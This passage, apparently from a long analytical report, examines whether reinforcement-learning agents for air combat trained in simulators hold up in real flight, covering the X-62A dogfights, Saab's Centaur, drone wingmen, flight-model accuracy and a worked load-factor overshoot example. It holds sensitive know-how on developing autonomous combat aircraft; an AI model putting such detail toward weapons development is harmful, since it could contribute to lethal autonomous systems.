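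Now suppose the policies differ in real skill, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The policy that scores highest in the simulator will score about 86 per cent there and about 79 per cent in the air. The team will still overestimate its performance by 7 points, but it will also have found a much better policy. Optimisation selects for both skill and simulator error, in proportions that depend on which varies more. Real training searches much harder than picking the best of 1,000, and simulator errors are not random, so the actual figures could be very different.

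Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, so the policy is less likely to learn a trick that works in only one of them. It does not help when every version omits the same thing. If none of them includes sensor noise, for example, the policy can still learn to rely on perfect sensors.

The third step is the easiest to challenge, because a team can test with a different model. In the first example, the lucky policy would score about 50 per cent in a second simulator with completely separate errors, which would expose the whole mistake. If the two simulators' errors had a correlation of one half, the policy would score about 58 per cent, exposing only half the mistake. Simulators from different companies may use the same aerodynamic data, so their errors are not necessarily independent. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can catch timing and rounding faults, but they usually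 still use the simulated aircraft.

Flight tests produce data that don't depend on a simulator. According to AFRL, the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of the jet's flight-critical code over 21 flights. Some of these changes may have corrected errors that had not shown up in simulation, though many were probably ordinary development. Flying let the team learn from the real aircraft, but the team kept changing the code as it tested, so results from early flights may not hold for the final version.

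The conclusion is therefore too broad. Independent models and real flights can reveal a simulator's errors, and so can an engineer who notices a simulated turn that no F-16 could make. But more runs in the same simulator will not correct an error that all the runs share. A million fights would give the simulated win rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, but the gap between simulation and real flight would still be unknown.

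Developers would have to rely on simulation most for claims about rare accidents, which are the hardest to check in real flight. According to Search, Air Force test guidance defines a negligible likelihood as one in ten million. Showing statistically that a failure is that rare takes about 30 million trials without that failure. At five minutes a trial, that is 2.5 million hours, which only a simulator could supply.

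Opponents create a separate problem, which would remain even if the simulator were perfect. The board game Go has exact rules, so a Go program trains in a simulator with no errors. Browne and colleagues note that attackers still beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human, in more than 97 per cent of games by exploiting its blind spots. They credit amateur players with the method, but a second program, trained specifically to beat KataGo, found it first and people copied it later. The example is therefore evidence both for and against relying on simulation, because training against copies of itself left KataGo with a serious weakness, but researchers found that weakness in simulation.

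### Human judgement over force

Better testing could answer only part of the humanitarian objection to autonomous weapons. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, a concern that testing could in principle meet. The Red Cross would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty requiring meaningful human control over force. A good record, simulated or real, will not change the mind of someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill.

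The law of armed conflict requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and weigh the expected civilian harm in each attack, which makes it hard to justify using an agent by its average performance in simulation. An agent that behaves properly in 99 per cent of simulated missions may still misbehave in the next mission a commander orders. The commander needs to know which conditions cause failures, and the simulator may not include them.

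Some people building or buying these aircraft share the concern. In 2022, Major General R. Scott Jobe, then a planner at Air Combat Command, said the Air Force saw no way to field autonomous lethal force both effectively and within the law of armed conflict (The War Zone, *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*). Tseng, whose company sells the software, told Inside Unmanned Systems that people should never hand a machine the moral decision to use lethal force. Australia's Air and Space Power Centre (2025) lists the move from partial to full autonomy as an ethical dilemma for these aircraft. The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) predicts that the aircraft will accompany human pilots for some time yet.

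Search describes American plans under which an agent may one day control a collaborative combat aircraft from engine start until it returns to base, except for choosing targets and using weapons. Supporters can therefore fairly say that the humanitarian objection concerns a weapon the Air Force does not plan to build.

The human role could become small in practice, though. According to The War Zone, David Alexander of General Atomics said in 2024 that a dozen such jets might soon discuss 50 times a second which of them should shoot a target, with a human still in the loop. Search describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who is too busy to instruct the agent more than once every five minutes. At those rates, the jets would hold 15,000 rounds of discussion between one human instruction and the next. The pilot might still approve every shot, but would be choosing from options that the machines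 had prepared, using information they had supplied.

Browne and colleagues doubt that supervision from a nearby fighter will work for long. It adds to the workload of a pilot who is already fighting, and an enemy can disable several drones by shooting down one controller or jamming the link. Under the Air Force's 2024 plan, a drone that lost contact would fly home by default. That is safe, but it creates an incentive to let the drone carry on alone. David Dunwoody, a Canadian officer, said on a panel with van Timmeren that, over the decades, people would hand over more and more control. Van Timmeren replied that this was a long way off because the work was still at such an early stage, Aerospace America reported.

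Air combat involves fewer civilians than ground combat, and Inside Unmanned Systems points out that a war zone is unlikely to contain civilian fighter jets. But it may still contain airliners. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Human judgement failed there, so keeping a person in charge is not enough by itself. Supporters of autonomy may argue that a machine would make fewer such mistakes, but they would need evidence from real sensors in crowded skies.

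### Facts that would help settle the dispute

- When an agent misbehaves in flight, how often is the cause something the simulator models badly, and how often something it leaves out? Better models would fix the first kind of fault. The second would favour Search's quick experiments, or more flying.
- For the same money, do agents developed first in simple environments fly a real aircraft better than agents trained only in detailed ones?
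- Which behaviours in the collaborative combat aircraft are learned, and do they fail more often in flight than the scripted ones?
- How closely do errors in the test models match errors in the training model?
- Can an agent cope in the air with tactics and sensor faults that its developers did not know about, and does it do so as well as a newly trained pilot?
- During a real fight, can a supervising pilot recognise a bad decision by the agent in time to stop it?

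## What flights of full-size aircraft have shown

Learned agents first flew a full-size fighter in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Most public information about these flights comes from the organisations that ran them. Officials have said that the agents flew safely and that some results differed from simulation, but they have not said how large the differences were.

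### The first X-62A flights

The X-62A made 12 flights with agents between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The dogfighting agents came from the four developers in DARPA's ACE programme. The agents for combat beyond visual range came from the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes, so pilots sometimes finished tests for both within hours.

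ACE had planned to fly its agents on small uncrewed aircraft first. Ryan Hefron, the Air Force officer who managed the programme, told DARPA that the X-62A let the team skip that stage and save a year or more. An agent could have crashed a small aircraft without endangering anyone, but because such an aircraft handles differently from an F-16, the flights would have shown little about how well an F-16 simulator had prepared the agents. Engineers can program the X-62A to imitate other aircraft, but on these flights it handled like an F-16.

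Each flight included many short tests with different starting positions and opponents. The agent flew a real jet, but the opponents and weapons existed only in software. Such tests can show whether the jet responds to commands as the training model predicted, but not how the agent copes with a real opponent or faulty sensor readings. This limitation matters most for the laboratory's long-range agents.

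Hefron said the team had no major problems but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results", and considered this normal. DARPA gave no examples, so the differences could have been anything from a slightly slower roll to a failed manoeuvre. An official from the laboratory's programme called it critical to fly the agents to check the difference between simulator and live flight, so both programmes probably have recordings that would allow a proper comparison.

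The laboratory reports that the agents stayed inside real airspace boundaries while manoeuvring. This is a modest success, since training can easily leave such rules out. It is unclear whether the agents had learned to do this or other software kept them inside.

Seven months later, on 25 July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory's agents flew an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, for three hours. The laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023) describes the agents as trained by machine learning. This flight and the MQ-20 flight of 2022 are among the few cases in which a developer has clearly said that a learned agent flew an uncrewed jet.

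### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

ACE made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. At least nine of them must have come after the December tests. In the last stage, which took a couple of weeks in September, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with passes in which the two jets flew nose to nose.

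In those passes the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the speed at which they were closing on each other, which seems likely, they were about a second apart:

1,200 miles per hour ≈ 1,760 feet per second

2,000 feet ÷ 1,760 feet per second ≈ 1.1 seconds

This left a safety pilot little time to correct a mistake, although 2,000 feet is much farther apart than the 100-foot passes Falco made in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The ACE team trained and tested its later agents to avoid collisions and to obey the rules that human pilots follow in practice combat. Because both the agents and the rules had changed, Falco's 5–0 win in simulation cannot be compared with the September flights to measure how well simulated behaviour carried over to real flight.

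Safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), writing for the 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials went further in a DARPA video, saying the X-62A never broke human norms for safe flight. These are the best safety results published for a learned agent in a fighter. But Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights, and only disconnections by the pilots. Officials have not said how often the X-62A's automatic safety system intervened.

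The flights were also few. Even if all 21 had passed without a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13 per cent of flights, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If only five included dogfights, the upper limit for dogfighting flights would be 45 per cent. Both calculations are valid only if the software stayed the same throughout, and it changed.

### Who won, and why officials would not say

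Breaking Defense reported that officials refused to release the agents' win-loss record, citing national security. Hefron said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing. James Valpiani, who then headed the Test Pilot School, said the larger aim was to learn how to apply machine learning to combat autonomy. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described dogfighting as a problem the team had to solve to start testing such software in the air.

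A win rate depends on the pilots, the rules and which aircraft starts with the advantage, and an agent might win by flying in a way that no air force would accept. The number of wins in flight would still be useful if DARPA published it with the starting positions, the rules and the same agent's win rate in simulation.

Some reports suggest that the agents did well. In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, described a DARPA briefing on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. He said "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but did not make clear whether the fights were real or simulated. Fortune (2024) reported that some versions on the X-62A were already beating human pilots, but gave no score. It also counted about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight, which would roughly double the earlier total of 21, unless Fortune was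 loosely restating that total.

Kendall attributed the advantage to reaction time, saying that a good pilot takes a few tenths of a second to do something and an AI takes a microsecond. A microsecond is far too short for a whole response. The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials whose rates were reported issued commands ten or fifty times a second, or one every 100,000 or 20,000 microseconds, and an F-16 takes time to roll whoever is flying it. An agent probably reacts sooner than a person, but by fractions of a second, and delays in real sensors and computers could reduce that lead.

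### What 100,000 changed lines imply

The ACE team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight. Breaking Defense reports that the team sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. The total is a poor measure of how wrong the simulator was. A policy's weights are data, so a team can retrain an agent and change its behaviour completely without editing any code. A new safety check might also take thousands of lines even if the simulator were perfect.

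The team went from installing its first agents on the X-62A to dogfighting a crewed jet in less than a year, which is encouraging for supporters of simulation. At two hours a flight and the 2026 rate for an F-16C, 21 flights would cost about $620,000. The real cost was surely much higher, because the X-62A is a one-off aircraft and many engineers worked on it. Even so, the result is roughly what supporters promise, since 21 flights is very little flying compared with the 111,000 hours that Heron's training would have taken.

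The agents in the September dogfights were no longer the product of simulation alone, since they had been through nine months of flights and software changes. The public does not know how they would have done without these. Gray, whose school flies the X-62A, told Fortune that "it's all guesswork" until you actually fly.

A team that keeps revising its software between tests until its flights go well may also end up with software that suits those particular flights. The usual check is to freeze the software and test it with pilots and starting positions that the developers have not seen. ACE officials have not described such a test.

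The flights therefore support training in simulation and then correcting the agent in the air, but not the stronger claim that good performance in simulation is enough by itself. ACE's managers do not make that claim.

### Saab and Helsing's Gripen E

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing flew a learned agent, Centaur, in a Gripen E, Saab's latest fighter. Centaur learned combat beyond visual range through self-play reinforcement learning, according to Helsing (2025). The flights, over the Baltic Sea, tested Centaur with data from the Gripen's own sensors, whereas the ACE agents in the X-62A dogfights had received their opponent's position and movement directly.

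Accounts of the flights differ. Saab (2025) reports three, the first on 28 May. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*, dates all three to 28 May, but Helsing gives the dates as 28 May and 3 June. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two were "conducted via a simulator" and that only the third was against a crewed Gripen D. Saab describes all three as real flights, so the first two probably had simulated opponents.

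Accounts also differ on how much Centaur controlled. Shephard Media reports that a pilot followed its commands, while Helsing says Centaur had full control of the manoeuvres. Saab says Centaur flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, which is consistent with most of both accounts. A safety pilot could take back control at any time, but neither Saab nor Helsing says whether this happened.

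Saab varied the distance, speed and angle at which the fights began, and in some tests switched off the data that Centaur received from command-and-control systems. Switching off the data was a good test because an enemy may jam the links that carry it, and an agent can come to depend on an input it always had in training. Saab did not give the useful result, which is how much worse Centaur did without the data.

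The project took less than six months from definition to flight. In *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, Jennings quotes Peter Nilsson, who runs advanced programmes at Saab's aircraft division, as saying there was "no comparison in my mind" for that speed. Helsing says that Centaur can gain decades of combat experience in as little as 24 hours. Gaining twenty years of experience in one day would mean running about 7,300 times faster than real time, compared with probably 130 times for Heron in 2020. At that speed, Helsing could easily have retrained Centaur between 28 May and 3 June. Neither company says whether it did, so the three flights may not have tested the same policy.

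Helsing also claims that Centaur already has "human-level capabilities" in complex missions. Three flights are too few to establish that, especially as no score was published and probably only one flight was against a real aircraft. Saab's next step was to analyse the flight data, train the agent further and fly again, much as ACE had done.

### A Chinese trial with small drones

Chinese military researchers reported a fight between an agent and a human-controlled aircraft in February 2023, seven months before the ACE dogfights. Huang Juntao of the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre led the project, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*. The human tried moves such as the "rolling scissors", slowing suddenly and changing course to make the pursuer overshoot, but none worked. The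 team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds.

According to FLYING's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*, both aircraft were small uncrewed aeroplanes, not full-size fighters, and the human flew one of them from the ground. A person on the ground cannot feel the aircraft turn and may have a poorer view of the opponent, which gives the software an advantage it would not have against a pilot in a cockpit. A later South China Morning Post article acknowledges the difference in scale, noting that American test pilots had taken dogfighting software into the air while China was still flying drones against drones.

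It is unclear whether the Chinese agent was a learned policy, so the trial may not be evidence about transfer from simulation. But Huang's team published its work in a peer-reviewed journal, *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, so outside engineers can examine the method. The American and European flights are known mainly through press releases and interviews.

### Agents in ordinary F-16s

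The VENOM flights that DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July moved agents from the X-62A, a one-off research jet, to the standard F-16. Valpiani, who by then managed the programme at DARPA, said the kit connects an agent to the flight controls and sensors "without changing the jet's core software". The team could rewrite flight-critical software on the X-62A as it went along, whereas the agent and kit on a VENOM aircraft have to work with the jet as it is.

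DARPA did not mention an opponent or publish any results. It calls the software an AI agent but does not say how it was trained. Reinforcement learning is likely, given the programme's origins in ACE. The flights so far show that the connection works, and DARPA presents them mainly as progress in building test equipment.

VENOM could provide better evidence later. Its F-16s have airframes similar to the X-62A's, so if DARPA flew the same agent unchanged on both, a difference in behaviour would point towards the computers, the delays or the connection to the controls. DARPA's next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use the VENOM jets to test several agents. Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it in the confusion of war.

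### Uncrewed jets that fly with fighters

Collaborative combat aircraft have flown more often since the summer of 2025, but most of these flights provide little evidence about learning. General Atomics first flew its YFQ-42A on 27 August that year, controlling it from a ground station, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Anduril's YFQ-44A made its first flight semi-autonomously that autumn. In a company statement quoted by Janes, Anduril's Levin said that the jet carries out a mission plan by itself and returns to land at the push of a button, while an operator watches; conventional software can do all of this.

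In February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew with mission software from two companies, Anduril and Shield AI, in a single flight with no opponent. Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that the jet took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over. Hivemind completed all its test points, including mission changes in flight, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026).

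Switching software in flight would let engineers compare a learned program with a hand-written one, after using the same simulator to predict how the jet would fly under each. An error in the model of the aircraft would tend to make both predictions wrong. If the jet differed from the prediction only under the learned program, training had probably exploited something in the simulator that was not true of the real jet. Neither company has reported making such a comparison or said which parts of its software were learned.

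Other flights have tested how a fighter pilot gives orders to these jets. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an older drone that stands in for the newer ones (Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025)). Army Recognition reported that a later exercise with the same two types used government-supplied reference autonomy software and included a patrol and a practice engagement. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A for the first time. The pilot gave broad tactical orders, and the drone's software carried them out by manoeuvring and performing simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026).

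Shield AI says the Hivemind formation flight that Stassis described in November took place on 26 October (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). Coordinating several aircraft is harder than flying one, so the flight is progress for the software, whether or not its behaviour was learned.

A YFQ-44A has also fired a real AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Earlier tests had checked that the jet carried out its operators' commands precisely. The firing tested the weapon's connection to the aircraft, not an agent's judgement about when to shoot.

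### The flights compared

In the table, "unclear" means that the developers' public statements and the news reports leave the point open.

| Flights | Learned agent? | Opponent | Did a safety pilot take over? | Simulated and flown paths compared in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE on the X-62A, December 2022 | Yes | Simulated | Unclear | No, only a remark that some results differed |
| AFRL on the X-62A, December 2022 | Yes | Simulated | Unclear | No |
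| Chinese drones, reported February 2023 | Unclear | Small drone with a human controller | No pilot aboard | Unclear |
| AFRL on the XQ-58A, July 2023 | Yes | None mentioned | No pilot aboard | No |
| ACE on the X-62A, September 2023 | Yes | Crewed F-16 | Not during the dogfights | No |
| Centaur on the Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Yes | Probably simulated twice, then a crewed Gripen D | Unclear | No |
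| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | Probably | None mentioned | Unclear | No |
| YFQ-44A under an F-22 pilot, October 2026 | Unclear | Simulated combat tasks | No pilot aboard | No |
| Hivemind formation, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No pilot aboard | No |

Only the ACE dogfights and the last Gripen flight clearly put a learned agent against a real aircraft. In both cases the opponent was a friendly pilot flying another version of the agent's own fighter, which was an F-16 in the ACE dogfights. The developers knew these aircraft far better than they could know an enemy's, so their simulators were unusually likely to be accurate. A harder test would use a different type of aircraft as the opponent, one whose performance the developers had to estimate.

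### Records that would measure the gap

Publishing the scores would help, but it takes many fights to measure a win rate. The policy in the earlier example wins 90 per cent of its fights in simulation. If it won 14 out of 20 in the air, its true win rate in flight could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent, and the gap between simulation and flight could be from 5 to 42 points. With 70 wins out of 100, the range for the gap would narrow to between 12 and 30 points, but the software would have to stay the same for all 100 fights.

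Recordings of individual flights could reveal more from less flying. With the right version of the policy and the simulator it trained in, engineers could replay each fight in three ways:

1. Give the policy the observations that it received in flight. If it now issues different commands, the cause probably lies in the flight computers or their timing.
2. Give the simulated aircraft the commands that the agent issued in flight. If it moves differently from the real jet, after allowing for wind, the model of the aircraft is wrong.
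3. Let the policy fly the whole fight again in the simulator, from the same starting point and against the opponent's recorded path. This shows how small errors build up.

The third replay is fair only for the first few seconds, because a real opponent would have reacted to what the agent did. Small errors also grow quickly, as Pope and colleagues found when rounding alone changed who won. For longer fights, it would make more sense to compare how close the aircraft came, how long each held a firing position, how hard the agent turned and how often it broke a limit.

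These figures should cover every flight, including the failures, and record every takeover by the pilot or the automatic safety system. If the reason for each software change were also logged, readers could see how many of the 100,000 lines related to errors in the simulator.

DARPA could publish a comparison of how the F-16 responds to an agent's commands in simulation and in real flight without revealing who won any of the fights. An air force has good reason to hide its tactics and how often they work, but much less reason to hide how the aircraft responds in an ordinary turn or roll, especially since the AlphaDogfight Trials used an unclassified model of the F-16.

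## How accurate the flight model must be, and what the agent should command

A flight model has to be accurate about whatever the policy relies on, which depends largely on what the agent commands. Almost every number in the model matters if the agent moves the control surfaces directly, but if it sends a new heading to an autopilot, how quickly the aircraft turns matters most, and engineers can measure that in a few flights.

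### Building a flight model from measurements

Modellers often start in a wind tunnel. They hold a scale model at one angle to the airflow, measure the forces and turning moments on it, then change the angle and measure again. Dividing the lift by the pressure of the moving air and by the wing area gives a lift coefficient, which also applies approximately to the full-size aircraft. The simulator runs the calculation the other way:

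L = ½ ρ V² S C

Here L is the lift, ρ the air density, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C the coefficient that the program looks up.

The tables cover only the angles of attack that somebody measured. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing, and a wing stalls and loses lift when that angle is too large. *Multiaxis nose-pointing-and-shooting in a biomimetic morphing-wing aircraft* (2022) compares its own simulation with a JSBSim model of the RQ-2 Pioneer, a small drone. That model is based on wind-tunnel data and is valid for angles of attack from −7 to 17 degrees. Beyond the end of its table, a simulator may just repeat the last entry, in which case the simulated wing never stalls. A policy rewarded for tight turns may then learn to fly at angles where the real aircraft would drop out of the turn.

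Flight data can extend or replace wind-tunnel data. In system identification, a pilot moves the controls in a known pattern, instruments record the response, and a program finds the coefficients that best reproduce it. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* describes three such flights with a small interceptor. The first flight relied on the autopilot's estimate of the angle of attack. The other two used a vane in the airflow to measure it, and lift rose with the angle more than twice as steeply as the first flight had suggested.

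At 20 metres per second and an angle of attack of 5 degrees, the coefficients the developers finally adopted give their 2.87-kilogram aircraft a load factor of about 2.3, compared with 1.3 for the coefficients from the first flight. A policy trained with the first-flight coefficients would pull much too hard in every tight turn.

One set of coefficients rarely fits everything an aircraft can do. Model stitching, the subject of Tobias and Tischler (2016), in *A Model Stitching Architecture for Continuous Full Flight-Envelope Simulation*, joins many local models into one:

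1. Fly steadily at one speed and height, and record the angles and control positions that keep the aircraft there (its trim).
2. Disturb the aircraft slightly and fit a linear model, in which the response is proportional to the disturbance.
3. Repeat at other speeds and heights.
4. In the simulator, interpolate between the stored values for the current speed and height, and put the resulting forces into the usual nonlinear equations of motion.

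For pitch, the calculation looks roughly like this:

q̇ = A (α − α₀) + B q + C (δ − δ₀)

The pitch rate q changes according to how far the angle of attack α and the elevator angle δ are from their trim values α₀ and δ₀. The program looks up the coefficients A, B and C and both trim values as the aircraft's speed and height change.

*Development and Validation of a Flight-Identified Full-Envelope Business Jet Simulation Model* (Berger, Tischler and colleagues, 2017) describes a stitched model of a Learjet built from flight data. Some of the co-authors were from the Air Force Test Pilot School. *Full Flight-Envelope Simulation and Piloted Fidelity Assessment of a Business Jet* (Tobias, Tischler and colleagues, 2015) reports pilots' assessment of an earlier stitched model, of a light business jet.

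Each linear model is accurate only near the steady flight condition it was derived from. A business jet is nearly always close to one of these conditions, but a fighter in a turning fight may be far from all of them, rolling quickly at a high angle of attack. Stitching therefore probably suits long-range combat better than dogfighting. Pilots' approval of the model is also limited evidence that it is good enough for training, because training can push a policy into flight conditions that no pilot thought to test.

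### Point-mass and six-degree-of-freedom models

The simplest useful model treats the aircraft as a moving point with a heading, a pitch angle and a bank angle. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used one to design a safety system for the X-62A. Two of its eight equations are:

ψ̇ = N g sin φ / (V cos θ)

Ṅ = (u − N) / τ

In the first equation, the heading ψ changes faster when the load factor N or the bank angle φ is larger, and more slowly when the airspeed V is higher. θ is the pitch angle and g is gravitational acceleration. In the second equation, the load factor approaches the commanded value u at a rate set by the time constant τ.

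This model has no wings, tail or control surfaces. It assumes that the angle of attack is zero and that the aircraft never slips sideways through the air, and it ignores wind. It has no equation for airspeed because the safety system did not control airspeed. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar seven-equation model from the full equations of motion. That model includes airspeed, but the controller commands acceleration directly, with no engine or drag to limit it.

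Such omissions do little harm when the task is to keep an aircraft inside a boundary, but they could ruin training for a dogfight. A hard turn adds drag and slows a real aircraft, so pilots have to judge when a better position is worth the lost speed. If hard turns don't slow the simulated aircraft, the policy will learn to turn hard all the time.

A model with six degrees of freedom calculates the angle of attack, the sideslip, the drag, and how the aircraft rotates when a control surface moves, but all of these results can still be wrong. For a fly-by-wire fighter, the model also needs an accurate copy of the flight control software, which strongly affects how the aircraft responds to the stick.

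The extra detail slows training. JSBSim needs so much processor time that Pope and colleagues could run only 21 copies of the simulator, even on a machine with 64 processors and eight graphics cards. The faster version of Sun and Tan's simulator runs a one-against-one fight at 104 times real time in a single process. Each 0.4-second decision needs at least 20 physics steps, because no step can exceed 0.02 seconds. At 104 times real time, one copy would take more than six weeks to fly the 12.7 years that Heron's agent probably flew.

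A point-mass model has fewer equations and no aerodynamic tables to search, and it can take longer time steps because it has no rapid pitching motion to follow. Neither team timed the two kinds of model on the same computer, so the time saved is uncertain. A model with six degrees of freedom need not be very slow. The interceptor's developers wrote a compact one with fixed coefficients and could retrain their policy from scratch in hours on ordinary processors, while Pope and colleagues' policies took up to a month to train. The tasks and networks were very different, so the physics explains only part of that gap.

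A more detailed flight model can also make learning less reliable. In *ACE*, a master's thesis unconnected with DARPA's programme of that name, Greco trained agents in a toy model and then in the more detailed JSBSim. Learning was consistent in the toy model as long as Greco designed the rewards carefully. In JSBSim, small changes to the reward or the start of a run had larger effects, and the policies oscillated more often. Greco also made the tasks harder along the way, with random targets and incomplete information, so the physics was not the only cause.

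### An overshoot that training left out

Suppose a team trains a dogfighting policy on the load-factor equation above, with a heavy penalty for exceeding 4 g. In level flight the load factor is 1. If the policy commands 4, the simulated aircraft responds like this:

N(t) = 4 − 3 e^(−t/τ)

The load factor approaches 4 g but never exceeds it, whatever the value of τ. The aircraft that turns more tightly usually wins the fight, so the policy will probably learn to command exactly 4 g whenever it turns hard.

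The real aircraft and its control system may behave more like a weight on a damped spring:

N̈ + 2ζω Ṅ + ω² N = ω² u

The natural frequency ω sets how fast the aircraft responds, and the damping ratio ζ sets how quickly any swing dies away. If ζ is below 1, the load factor passes the commanded value before it settles. The overshoot, as a fraction of the step, is

exp(−πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

With ζ at 0.6, the overshoot is about 0.095 of the step. The step from 1 to 4 g is 3 g, so the load factor overshoots by 0.28 g and peaks at 4.28 g. The policy therefore exceeds the limit every time it pulls hard from level flight, although it never commands more than 4 g. A pull from 0.2 g to 4 g would overshoot by 0.36 g.

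The error can also affect the policy's later decisions. No training observation included a load factor above 4, so nobody knows what the network will command at 4.28.

An extra 0.28 g may not harm the airframe, but if a safety monitor disconnects the agent at 4 g, the overshoot will trigger it in every hard turn. Singletary and colleagues measured similar overshoots, of a fraction of a g, on the X-62A after designing with the first-order equation.

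An easy fix is to leave a margin. If the agent commands 3.74 g, the load factor N peaks at 4 g and settles back to 3.74 g. In a level turn at a given speed, the turn rate is proportional to √(N² − 1), so this margin reduces it by about 7 per cent.

A policy trained on the correct second-order response could avoid even that drawback. It could command 3.74 g until the load factor peaked at 4 g, then command 4 g and hold the load factor there without overshoot. In this case, a more accurate model would make the agent safer and better at fighting.

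### Correcting the model, or training around its errors

The most direct remedy is system identification, in which the team records several hard pulls, fits ω and ζ to them, and retrains the policy. But the team must choose an equation that can produce overshoot. Fitting the first-order equation to the same flights would give the best possible τ but still predict no overshoot.

The errors left after fitting can reveal such a mistake, because a sound model's errors should look like random noise. In the interceptor's model, the lift errors were correlated over time, and the developers suspected that their thrust model was too simple. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the model scored at most 0.80 for lift and 0.13 for sideways force. The developers decided that this was good enough and relied on randomisation to cover the remaining errors.

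System identification also gives little information about flight conditions that the team did not record. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Guidance for Fixed-wing UAVs Using Identified Control Augmented Dynamics* (2018) fitted a model to a small drone and tested it against more than a minute of new flight data. The largest errors came when the drone held its maximum bank while flying faster than in the flights used for fitting. Dogfighting agents spend much of their time flying this way.

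With domain randomisation, the simulator in the overshoot example might draw a new ζ for each fight from within 30 per cent of 0.6. The overshoot after a 3 g step would then range from 0.06 to 0.70 g. To stay within the limit at every ζ, a single fixed command could be at most 3.43 g, and the aircraft would turn about 15 per cent more slowly than at 4 g. The true aircraft needs a reduction of only 7 per cent, so the rest of the lost turn rate guards against values of ζ that the aircraft does not have.

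A policy with some memory could do better by observing how the aircraft responds and adjusting. But if the team varied only τ in the first-order model, the load factor would never overshoot, whether τ varied by 30 per cent or 300 per cent.

The interceptor's developers increased the variation in each airframe parameter step by step to 30 per cent, a figure they took from earlier work. They write that so much variation lowers performance and that they do not know whether the policy needed it.

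Another remedy keeps the physics model and adds a learned correction. Engineers fly the aircraft, compare its motion with the simulator's prediction, and fit a function to the difference. They then add the function to the simulator and continue training. Kaufmann and colleagues did this in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) to train a quadcopter that beat human champions. An earlier paper, *High-fidelity rotorcraft simulation model* (2019), similarly improves a helicopter model by adding terms that have no basis in physics.

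Some newer drone work has relied on randomisation instead. Ferede and colleagues (2025) used it to train one network that could fly physically different quadcopters, and the interceptor's developers cite that result as a reason for their approach.

To reproduce the overshoot in the example, a learned correction needs the load factor's rate of change, or a short history, as well as the current load factor and the command. When the command is 4 g, the load factor can be at 4 g both while it is still rising and after it has settled. A correction that receives only those two numbers gives the same output in both cases. Like any fit, the correction is also a guess outside the conditions covered by the recorded flights. If it overestimates the aircraft's performance there, further training may push the policy into those conditions.

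The last remedy is to fly the policy, correct the simulator, retrain and repeat. This can reveal errors nobody predicted, but each round produces a new policy, and earlier flights are weaker evidence of how it will behave. Retraining that fixes a load-limit violation, for example, may introduce a different fault.

Retraining takes time as well. The interceptor's developers trained more than 120 policies, and they usually had to restart training when they changed what a policy observed. After their flights, they found a serious error in the simulator's physics, but they kept the flawed policy so that all their flight results would come from the same one.

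### Diagnosing the interceptor's faults

The interceptor study traces several of the policy's faults to specific causes. The interceptor has a wingspan of 1.7 metres, and one neural network moves its throttle and control surfaces directly. With the virtual targets described earlier, which took the camera out of the test, the aircraft passed through a stationary target in five of six attempts and came within three metres of a moving one in four of eight. It then intercepted a real aircraft in three of six attempts, with the pilots steering away to avoid a collision.

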